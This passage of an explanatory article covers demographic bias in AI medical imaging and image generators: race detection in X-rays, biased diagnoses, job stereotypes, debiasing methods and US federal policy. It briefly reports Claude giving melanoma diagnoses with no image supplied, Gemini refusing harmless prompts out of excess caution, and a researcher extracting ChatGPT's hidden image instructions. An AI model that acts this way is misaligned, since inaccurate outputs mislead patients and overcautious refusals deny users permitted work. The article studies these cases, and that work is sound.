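None of these clues was nearly as predictive as the image itself. In one test, though, training on data with the same mix of diseases in each group lowered the AUC to 0.75. Disease patterns may therefore contribute, although balancing the data may also have left fewer images to learn from.

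The programs could still predict race from badly degraded X-rays. One-ninth of the image was usually enough for nearly full accuracy, and the programs did better than chance even when the image was shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. They could also predict race from a version that kept only fine texture, which the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize as an X-ray.

Later research suggests that AI recognises race in X-rays partly from how the images are made. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that technical factors in taking an X-ray affect how well AI recognises race, and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays that a model had confidently classified as coming from white patients with those it had confidently classified as coming from Asian patients, using a program that describes differences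 between sets of images in words. The paper concluded that the model relied largely on cues unrelated to biology.

Gichoya and colleagues found that programs could predict race even when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. Differences between hospitals therefore can't fully explain the result, but staff within one hospital might still position patients or adjust the machine differently depending on the patient's race.

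A model that can detect race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Yang and colleagues showed that CheXzero's internal data contains information about race. A simple classifier recovered it with an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients, while three experienced radiologists did only slightly better than chance. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes more direct evidence that models use demographic information in diagnosis: the models that predicted demographics best also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This is still a correlation, and some other difference between the models could explain it.

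Gichoya and colleagues doubted that developers could remove racial information from scans, because it was spread across the whole image. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, had some success by cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs, which reduced the model's reliance on race without making its diagnoses less accurate. This fits Gichoya and colleagues' earlier finding that the areas outside the lungs revealed race better than the lungs did.

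### Skin cancer and the examples in a prompt

Doctors can adapt a general chat model to a medical task by putting solved cases in the prompt. The choice of cases can change the model's bias, as with the captioned photographs described earlier. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024.

One task was to decide from a photograph whether a skin lesion was cancerous. Biopsies had established the right answers. The researchers compared lesions on light skin (types I and II on the Fitzpatrick scale) with lesions on dark skin (types V and VI), and a quarter of the lesions in each group were cancerous.

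Xu and colleagues first kept the number of training examples fixed but made cancer more common among the examples for one skin tone. The models then predicted cancer more often for that skin tone in new photographs, with a gap of up to 30 percentage points between the groups. In a similar test, the researchers varied how often women and men in the training chest X-rays had a collapsed lung, and the gap reached only about 10 points. They suggest the gap was smaller because the models could recognise skin tone easily but had trouble recognising a patient's sex from an X-ray.

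Showing models examples with equal cancer rates for light and dark skin didn't reliably remove bias. Without examples, GPT-4o predicted cancer about equally often for both. With them, it predicted cancer about 10 percentage points more often for dark skin. Gemini predicted cancer about 20 points more often for dark skin without examples, and the examples reduced this gap slightly.

Predicting cancer more often isn't the same as being more accurate, so the researchers also calculated an F1 score for GPT-4o:

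F1 = 2 × cancers found ÷ (2 × cancers found + false alarms + missed cancers)

Adding examples to the prompt raised the F1 score for dark skin and lowered it for light skin. This happened whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or both, so a developer couldn't have used their skin tones to predict which group would benefit. But the test set had only 104 photographs, including about 13 cancers for each skin tone, so finding or missing one more cancer would change a group's detection rate by nearly 8 percentage points.

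Image generators could also affect dermatology, for example if teachers use them to illustrate diseases. In Balestri's audit, GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly light-skinned people. If it did the same when drawing eczema, students would see few examples of how the disease looks on dark skin. However, naming a disease in the prompt may change which skin tones the model draws.

### A diagnosis without an image

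A technical fault could leave a chat model with a patient's details but no scan. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested this situation with prompts that asked for a final diagnosis and falsely claimed that an image was attached. Each prompt either described the patient as a 32- or 65-year-old white, Black or "brown" man or woman, or gave no description.

Vohra sent each version 100 times to three recent models. The table shows the most common diagnosis and how often the model gave it.

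| Missing image | Stated patient | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | No description | No diagnosis | Pneumonia, 7% |
| Chest X-ray | Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 43% | Sarcoidosis, 77% |
| Chest X-ray | Black woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 13% | Sarcoidosis, 77% |
| Chest X-ray | White man, 32 | No diagnosis | Collapsed lung, 54% |
| Chest X-ray | White woman, 32 | No diagnosis | Sarcoidosis, 53% |
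| Skin mole | White man, 65 | Melanoma, 94% | Melanoma, 40% |
| Skin mole | White woman, 65 | Melanoma, 5% | Melanoma, 30% |
| Skin mole | Black man, 65 | No diagnosis | Seborrhoeic keratosis, 58% |

Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, melanoma is a dangerous skin cancer, and seborrhoeic keratosis is a harmless growth. The third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely gave a diagnosis, and no single disease appeared in more than 6% of its answers for any description.

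The differences are much larger than those caused by rewording the prompt. Vohra measured both with a score from 0, when two sets of answers have the same mix of diagnoses, to 1, when they share no diagnoses. When Claude diagnosed moles, describing the patient as a 65-year-old white man changed its answers by 0.83, while rewording the prompt changed them by at most 0.08.

When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude stopped diagnosing the white man altogether. The same change hardly affected GPT-5.4's answers in the case Vohra tested.

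In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude acknowledged in its written explanation that the image was missing but still entered a disease in the separate diagnosis field. A person who read the explanation might ignore the diagnosis, but hospital software that copied only the diagnosis field would record melanoma.

Vohra notes that the models might reflect real disease rates, since melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. This could explain which disease a model names, but it can't justify Claude's answers about moles. Most moles are harmless even in older white men, so a model guessing from disease rates would answer melanoma less than 94% of the time.

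### The same scan with a different patient

A patient's stated race and sex affect a model's answers much less when the model also has a scan and a medical history. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) used eight versions of each of 286 published teaching cases. The versions differed only in whether they described the patient as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, and as male or female. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed every version twice, once from the images and once from a written description of them.

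GPT-5 was right in 48–51% of cases when it saw the images, whatever the patient's stated race and sex. Radiologists in an earlier study of cases from the same series were right 48% of the time. Claude and Gemini were right in 24–29% of cases.

Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models are biased, because 14 differences between groups were statistically significant and the group with lower accuracy was most often Black patients. But they made 288 comparisons without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 14 significant differences.

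The 14 results also overlap, since three of them come from a single figure, Gemini's unusually high accuracy of 28.9% for Hispanic women under one prompt. The study therefore gives little evidence that these models diagnose any group less accurately because of a stated race or sex.

The researchers also recommend asking the models to think step by step, since none of the significant differences occurred with that prompt. This is weak evidence that the prompt reduces bias, because there may have been no bias to begin with.

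These results don't contradict those for CheXzero. Horiuchi and colleagues changed only the words, so each scan still came from the same patient. Their test can't show whether a model reads scans from Black patients less accurately because of something in the image.

### Who looks like a health worker?

Models also link health jobs with particular groups. The six image generators described earlier drew every nurse as a woman. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar links in four CLIP models. For each of 33 jobs, the models picked the 100 photographs that best matched a prompt such as "Photo of a dentist". The photographs came from FairFace, which has similar numbers of people from seven racial groups, so each group would make up about 14% of an even selection. The table shows averages across the four models.

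| Job | Men | Largest racial group |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance driver | 91% | Indian, 31% |
| Psychiatrist | 86% | White, 28% |
| Cardiologist | 82% | Indian, 34% |
| Surgeon | 68% | Indian, 33% |
| Speech therapist | 21% | White, 30% |
| Midwife | 6% | Black, 39% |
| Nurse | 4% | Latino, 24% |

The paper's title overstates the result for surgeons. Indian people were the largest group and appeared more than twice as often as they would have in an even split between groups, but two-thirds of the "surgeons" were not Indian.

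The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. Men made up 78% and 81% of the dermatologists picked by two of the models, but 24% and 13% of those picked by the other two. Across all jobs, one OpenCLIP model picked 63% men and another picked 39%. Both learned from the same dataset, LAION-2B, so the training images alone can't explain the difference.

The photographs weren't matched for clothing or background, so a model may have picked some people because of a white coat or an office setting. The study also didn't test the models in practical use, such as searching for staff photographs or screening job applicants.

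### Training a model to ignore race or gender

Yi, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *AdFair-CLIP*, tried to reduce bias in a CLIP model for chest X-rays by making it harder to recover a patient's race or gender from the model's internal data. They trained two parts against each other. The main model learned to match X-rays with doctors' reports, while a second network tried to guess the patient's race or gender from the main model's data. The main model adjusted itself to minimise

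matching error − 0.3 × the second network's guessing error

so it improved by matching better or by making the second network guess worse. The second network kept learning too, which forced the main model to hide the information more thoroughly.

The table compares separate versions trained for race and gender with an ordinary CLIP model trained on the same X-rays. The gap is the largest difference between groups in either the share of disease found or the share of false alarms.

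| Model | Accuracy | Gap between racial groups | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 57.8% | 15.8 points | 11.6 points |
| AdFair-CLIP, race version | 60.9% | 6.0 points | – |
| AdFair-CLIP, gender version | 58.8% | – | 8.7 points |

Reducing the bias didn't lower accuracy compared with ordinary CLIP. The race version performed about as well as other specialised chest X-ray models, while the gender version did slightly worse.

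The test used only 450 images, 90 for each of five diseases. The race version's three-point gain in accuracy amounts to about 14 more images classified correctly, so the result is better evidence that the method does little harm than that it improves diagnosis. The method also reduced racial gaps less when the researchers trained the model on one hospital's X-rays and then adapted it to another's. Averaged over five measures, the gaps fell by 32%, compared with 54% in the original test.

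### Effects on patients

None of these experiments measured what happened to patients. Gichoya and colleagues write that AI models appear to use racial information to produce different health outcomes, but they measured predictions of race, not health. They also say the study did not establish any new disparities in accuracy.

A model's missed diagnosis harms a patient only if it affects their care. A radiologist who also reads the X-ray may catch the mistake. Radiologists can check a recommendation against more evidence than the people in the hiring experiment could, though they may be short of time.

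A model could help every group of patients and still make their care less equal. Suppose that doctors working alone miss 20% of cases of a disease in both Black and white patients, and that with a model's help they miss 15% in Black patients and 10% in white patients. Both groups would get better care, but a gap of five percentage points would appear between them. To tell whether a real model does this, researchers would need to compare missed diagnoses in each group with and without the model, and follow the patients to see whose treatment came too late.

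## What reduces the bias, and what should a model show by default?

Developers can reduce bias by rebalancing the training data, tuning the model, steering it while it makes a picture, or rewriting the user's prompt. Each method has helped in some tests, but some attempts to add diversity have overshot, replacing one nearly uniform set of people with another. Every method also needs a target, and people disagree about what it should be.

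### Rebalancing the training data

Removing images from the training data can unintentionally worsen bias. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that after the company filtered out explicit images, its models sometimes drew more men and fewer women. The filter had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*. OpenAI then gave the scarcer images, such as those of women, more influence during training, which shrank both changes to about 1%. This corrected the bias the filter had introduced but left any earlier imbalance in place.

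In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a more ambitious kind of rebalancing on more than 150 CLIP models. They measured two kinds of bias. Representation bias is an overall tendency to favor one gender, such as rating "man" a better match than "woman" for pictures that give no clue about gender. Association bias is a link between a gender and particular jobs.

The program labels the images and captions by perceived gender and job. It then sets each example's probability of staying in the dataset so that women and men are equally common and gender is unrelated to job. This discarded about 10% of the examples.

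In one version, the program also removed links between gender and objects such as computers and briefcases. Otherwise, CLIP might still associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and men appear with machines elsewhere in the data. This step reduced representation bias but made association bias worse than simpler rebalancing did, probably because the program couldn't meet so many conditions at once.

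The timing of the balanced data affected only representation bias, which fell greatly when just the last 10% of training used balanced data. Association bias fell gradually as the amount of balanced data increased, whether that data came first or last. A short round of extra training on balanced data may therefore fix a general lean toward men but leave most job stereotypes in place.

Rebalancing made the CLIP models better at classifying images but worse at matching images with captions, because it removed many examples that showed people. Using cleaner data and a newer design called SigLIP avoided this decline, and accuracy on a standard image test rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

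Rebalancing reduced the bias only modestly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues gave SigLIP a photograph of a man and one of a woman and had it pick which person did a certain job. For the most skewed job, it picked one gender about 69% of the time before rebalancing and 65% after. Across three sets of photographs, the gap between the genders shrank by 12% to 28%. They conclude that rebalancing helps but isn't enough alone. They didn't test image generators.

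### Tuning the model

Developers can also adjust a model after its main training. Friedrich and colleagues list several ways to do this for image generators. One penalises the model during tuning when the mix of people in its pictures differs from a target. Another leaves most of the model unchanged and trains a special "fair" token, a word-like input that the program adds to every prompt. Training a chest X-ray model to hide patients' race, as described earlier, applies a similar idea to image interpretation.

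These methods need a lot of computing power, memory and time. They also fix the target in advance, so a developer who wants equal shares for one customer and shares that match the workforce for another may have to tune the model twice.

### Steering each picture

Friedrich and colleagues designed a method called Fair Diffusion that needs no extra training. It changes how the model removes noise from a picture:

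1. A lookup table lists the words that need steering, such as "firefighter", and the program checks the user's prompt against it.
2. The program chooses a direction at random. Half the time it steers toward "female person" and away from "male person", and half the time it does the reverse.
3. At each step, the model estimates the noise without a prompt, with the user's prompt, and with each of the two steering phrases.
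4. The program combines these estimates and subtracts some of the noise.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the picture is finished.

The combined estimate is

ε(no prompt) + *s* × [ε(user's prompt) − ε(no prompt)] + γ

where ε is an estimate of the noise and *s* controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. An ordinary generator uses only the first two terms. Fair Diffusion adds γ, which pushes the picture toward one steering phrase and away from the other.

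The researchers tested this on the jobs they had used to audit Stable Diffusion 1.5, grouped by whether the training images showed mostly women or mostly men. In both groups, the median share of women ended up between 46% and 54%, the range the researchers had defined as fair. Some jobs still fell outside that range, but with 250 pictures per job, about one in five would fall outside it by chance even if the model drew women exactly half the time.

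The steered pictures kept most of their original composition, and the method also worked for three age groups. It had trouble with "dishwasher", probably because the word also means a machine. Each step takes more computation than usual because the model makes extra noise estimates.

The random switch can produce any split a user wants, such as 16% women for engineers. But a lookup table doesn't account for context. An entry that specifies 50% women for "soldier" could also apply to "a Roman soldier".

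### Rewriting the prompt

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt before the model generates an image. In July 2022, OpenAI said it had begun adjusting DALL-E 2's results when a prompt such as "firefighter" didn't specify race or gender. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were then 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, so the increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

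OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the next version of this approach. In an early trial, the people in DALL-E 3's pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI therefore changed ChatGPT's instructions so that it would describe more varied people when expanding a user's request.

OpenAI scored how well the rewritten prompts matched the behaviour it wanted. These scores are meaningful only for comparing setups. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the new ones 64.0. Adding a second language model to rewrite the prompt again raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0, partly because it was faster.

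OpenAI also reported that early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human features to things that weren't human. It found that describing one person could also change how the model drew another. When a prompt described a woman playing the violin beside an "Asian" guitarist, DALL-E 3 tended to draw her as Asian too, but the word "African" didn't have this effect.

The instructions also changed without notice. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article, describes instructions that the researcher Derek Leben extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023. They included a rule to assign people different ancestries with "EQUAL probability", which was gone a month later.

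Rewriting can also hinder people who know what they want. The same article cites an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce a target picture. Automatic rewriting cut DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%. The experiment tested rewriting in general and didn't isolate words about race or gender. OpenAI's tools for developers now return the rewritten prompt, so developers can at least check what changed.

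### When users ask for diversity

Users can try the same remedy themselves. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) gave five models neutral prompts for five jobs, such as "A CEO in an office", and then prompts that asked for diversity. Human annotators labelled the roughly 500 pictures. The table shows some of the results, with shares for race in the order Asian, Black, White.

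| Model and job | Race, neutral prompt | Race, diversity prompt | Women, neutral prompt | Women, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, software engineer | 30 / 0 / 70% | 33 / 33 / 33% | 0% | 43% |
| DALL-E 3, chief executive | 80 / 10 / 10% | 40 / 20 / 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Imagen 4, software engineer | 0 / 0 / 100% | 70 / 20 / 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Grok-2, chief executive | 10 / 0 / 90% | 50 / 20 / 30% | 0% | 100% |
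| SDXL Turbo, nurse | 0 / 0 / 100% | 0 / 100 / 0% | 100% | 100% |
| FLUX.1-dev, nurse | 10 / 0 / 90% | 17 / 0 / 83% | 100% | 100% |

FLUX.1-dev's images of software engineers became much more varied, while its images of nurses hardly changed. SDXL Turbo went from generating only white nurses to only Black nurses, which is no more diverse.

Across the 25 combinations of model and job, the neutral prompts produced eight all-male sets and seven all-female sets. The diversity prompts produced no all-male sets but 13 all-female ones, so the number of single-gender sets fell only from 15 to 13. The number of sets without any white people rose from five to 11.

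Each set had only ten pictures, so small changes mean little. But a model that drew women half the time would produce ten people of the same gender only about once in 512 sets, so chance can't explain the pattern. Raza and colleagues also left Latino and Middle Eastern people out of the percentages because there were few of them.

One likely reason for the overcorrection is that the model draws each picture without information about the other nine. When a prompt asks for diversity, the model may therefore draw someone from an under-represented group every time. Fair Diffusion avoids this because its random switch varies the people from one picture to the next.

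### Gemini's historical pictures

Google's chat app Gemini began making pictures of people in early February 2024, and Google switched the feature off about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Because Google has users all over the world, it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people when someone asked for football players or a person walking a dog, for example. If a user asked for a white veterinarian or people from a particular period of history, Gemini was supposed to follow the request.

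The tuning didn't make enough exceptions. Gemini varied people's race or sex even when these were known, and the pictures that caused the outcry included popes, Vikings and America's founding fathers. Raghavan also said that Gemini had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

Google promised extensive testing before it would let Gemini generate images of people again. In a note to staff, chief executive Sundar Pichai also promised new product guidelines, a better launch process and structural changes, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. In its explanation, Google didn't say how the tuning worked or whether Gemini also rewrote prompts, so outsiders can't tell which part of the system failed.

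Gemini generates images of people again, but it may no longer show the range Google said it wanted. In Balestri's 2026 audit of a newer Gemini model, the labelling program classified nobody as Black or Asian, although the audit used the API, not the consumer app.

### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports some of the most detailed demographic results any developer has published for an image generator. The table shows its results for prompts that asked for one person without specifying race or gender, such as "a doctor". The last row comes from a separate test.

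| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian people | 7% | 2% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |
| Pictures that matched a known answer, such as the founding fathers | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o did better than DALL-E 3 on most rows, including the test for Gemini's kind of mistake, although its pictures showed a smaller share of East Asian people. For 54% of the prompts, all 20 of its pictures showed the same gender. A model that drew men 90% of the time would still include at least one woman in 88% of sets of 20 pictures, so GPT-4o must have drawn one gender more than 90% of the time for many of these prompts.

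Tests of DALL-E 3 have produced conflicting figures. OpenAI found that 90% of the people the model drew were white, but Klassert and colleagues found 43%. Raza and colleagues found that 60% to 100% of the people it drew for neutral prompts were Asian, depending on the job. The tests used different prompts and labels, but changes in OpenAI's instructions for rewriting prompts may also have contributed to the differences.

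OpenAI said in the addendum that it planned to tune the model on more diverse examples and to measure progress with the same statistics. But its 2026 system cards for ChatGPT Images don't include those statistics, such as the share of women or of any racial group in pictures from neutral prompts. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) covers deepfakes, biological risks and how well the filters catch forbidden pictures. The later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* adds results for categories such as hate, violence and political content.

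OpenAI may still be testing for bias, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it met its own goal. Results in the hate category can't show whether it did, because a model could pass that test perfectly and still draw every engineer as a white man.

### Whom should a model draw?

When a model generates a picture of a person, it can't leave gender and skin colour unspecified, as a sentence can. People have proposed at least five defaults.

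#### Equal shares

A request for "a doctor" doesn't favour a man or a woman, so drawing each half the time avoids an assumption that the user didn't make. It also avoids copying the effects of past discrimination into new pictures. Friedrich and colleagues used this equal split as their target.

For race, though, the result depends on which groups are used. Three of the seven groups in OpenAI's test are Asian (East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian), so equal shares would make 43% of the people Asian. With the five groups in the FOCUS dataset, which has a single Asian category, the figure would be 20%. Equal shares can also mislead viewers about a job, for instance by showing half of all nurses as men.

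#### The actual workforce

Someone illustrating a news story about nurses may want pictures that resemble real nurses. Workforce shares also give auditors an external figure to check against, and matching them would make many models' images less stereotyped.

Critics can reply that a job's workforce partly reflects who had the chance to enter it. A default that matches the workforce would also show many users little variety. If 16% of engineers were women, about half of the users who asked for four engineers would see only men. The rule also doesn't cover most everyday activities, such as walking a dog, because they have no workforce to match.

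#### The user's country

A school in Japan and a school in Nigeria will probably want different people in a picture of a classroom. OpenAI said in 2025 that its eventual goal was to fit results to the user's location when the prompt doesn't specify the details.

But users don't always want pictures of the place they're in. A Norwegian charity might need pictures of farmers in Kenya. Members of a small minority would still rarely see people like themselves. The model can also overrepresent the local majority. When Klassert and colleagues wrote their prompts in German, which may have acted as a clue to location, 97% of the faces from Stable Diffusion 3 were white.

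#### The world's population

A company with users everywhere could apply one standard to everyone, without collecting anybody's location. This was OpenAI's stated aim in 2022.

The weakness of this rule is that hardly anyone lives in a place whose population resembles the world's. Most people live in Asia, so a model that followed the rule closely would draw mostly Asian people for a user in Brazil. By 2023, OpenAI had acknowledged that its defaults might not match the population of any specific culture or region.

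#### Asking the user

Users know what the picture is for, so asking them would prevent many mistakes. Friedrich and colleagues also want users to have control, and their lookup table lets anyone set the share of each group in the images.

However, users would tire of answering a question before every picture, and when software requests thousands of pictures automatically, nobody is there to answer. Many users would also say they don't mind, so the model would still need a default. Saved preferences, which OpenAI offers through its personalisation settings, avoid the repeated questions but only help people who know about them.

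#### Does correction falsify reality?

The most common objection to changing a model's output is that it replaces the truth with what someone wishes were true. The Gemini pictures are good evidence for this. We know what the founding fathers looked like, and Gemini depicted them inaccurately because of a correction meant to reduce bias.

The usual reply is that uncorrected models don't show reality either. The models in the hospital audit drew no male nurses, and women made up 10% of the engineers drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 16% of engineers in the United States.

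This reply shows that leaving a model alone isn't a neutral choice, but it doesn't justify every correction. Raising the share of women engineers from 10% to 16% would make the pictures more accurate, while raising it to 50% would make them less accurate. Someone who prefers 50% needs a different argument, such as the value of showing girls that they could become engineers. So far, the experiments on how pictures affect beliefs support that argument only weakly.

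Both sides can agree that a model should depict historical figures accurately and follow explicit instructions, and developers can test for this separately, as OpenAI did in 2025. The remaining dispute is about how a model should depict imaginary people. Here only the overall mix of pictures can mislead, since no single picture of an imaginary person can be false.

### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings, and attributes this to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. Google agrees that its tuning caused the errors but says they were unintended.

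The order's requirements apply to large language models, although this example is about pictures. Models must be truthful and must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. By that standard, a hidden instruction to vary people's ancestry would probably be riskier for a company than a setting users can see and change. The order doesn't directly restrict what companies sell to the public, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate the private market.

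In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on how agencies should apply the order (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting companies evaluate their own models and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

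The order is still in force, but agencies are applying it differently. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" from its standard contract clause for AI. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reports that the clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but objected that nobody knows exactly what that phrase means.

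A day later, the Pentagon issued contract templates that use the order's principles more directly. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's memo calls compliance mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the wording. Companies must supply enough information for officials to judge whether a model complies. The principles quoted in coverage of the memo call for accuracy and neutrality, but they don't specify how often a model should draw a woman when an official asks for a picture of an engineer.
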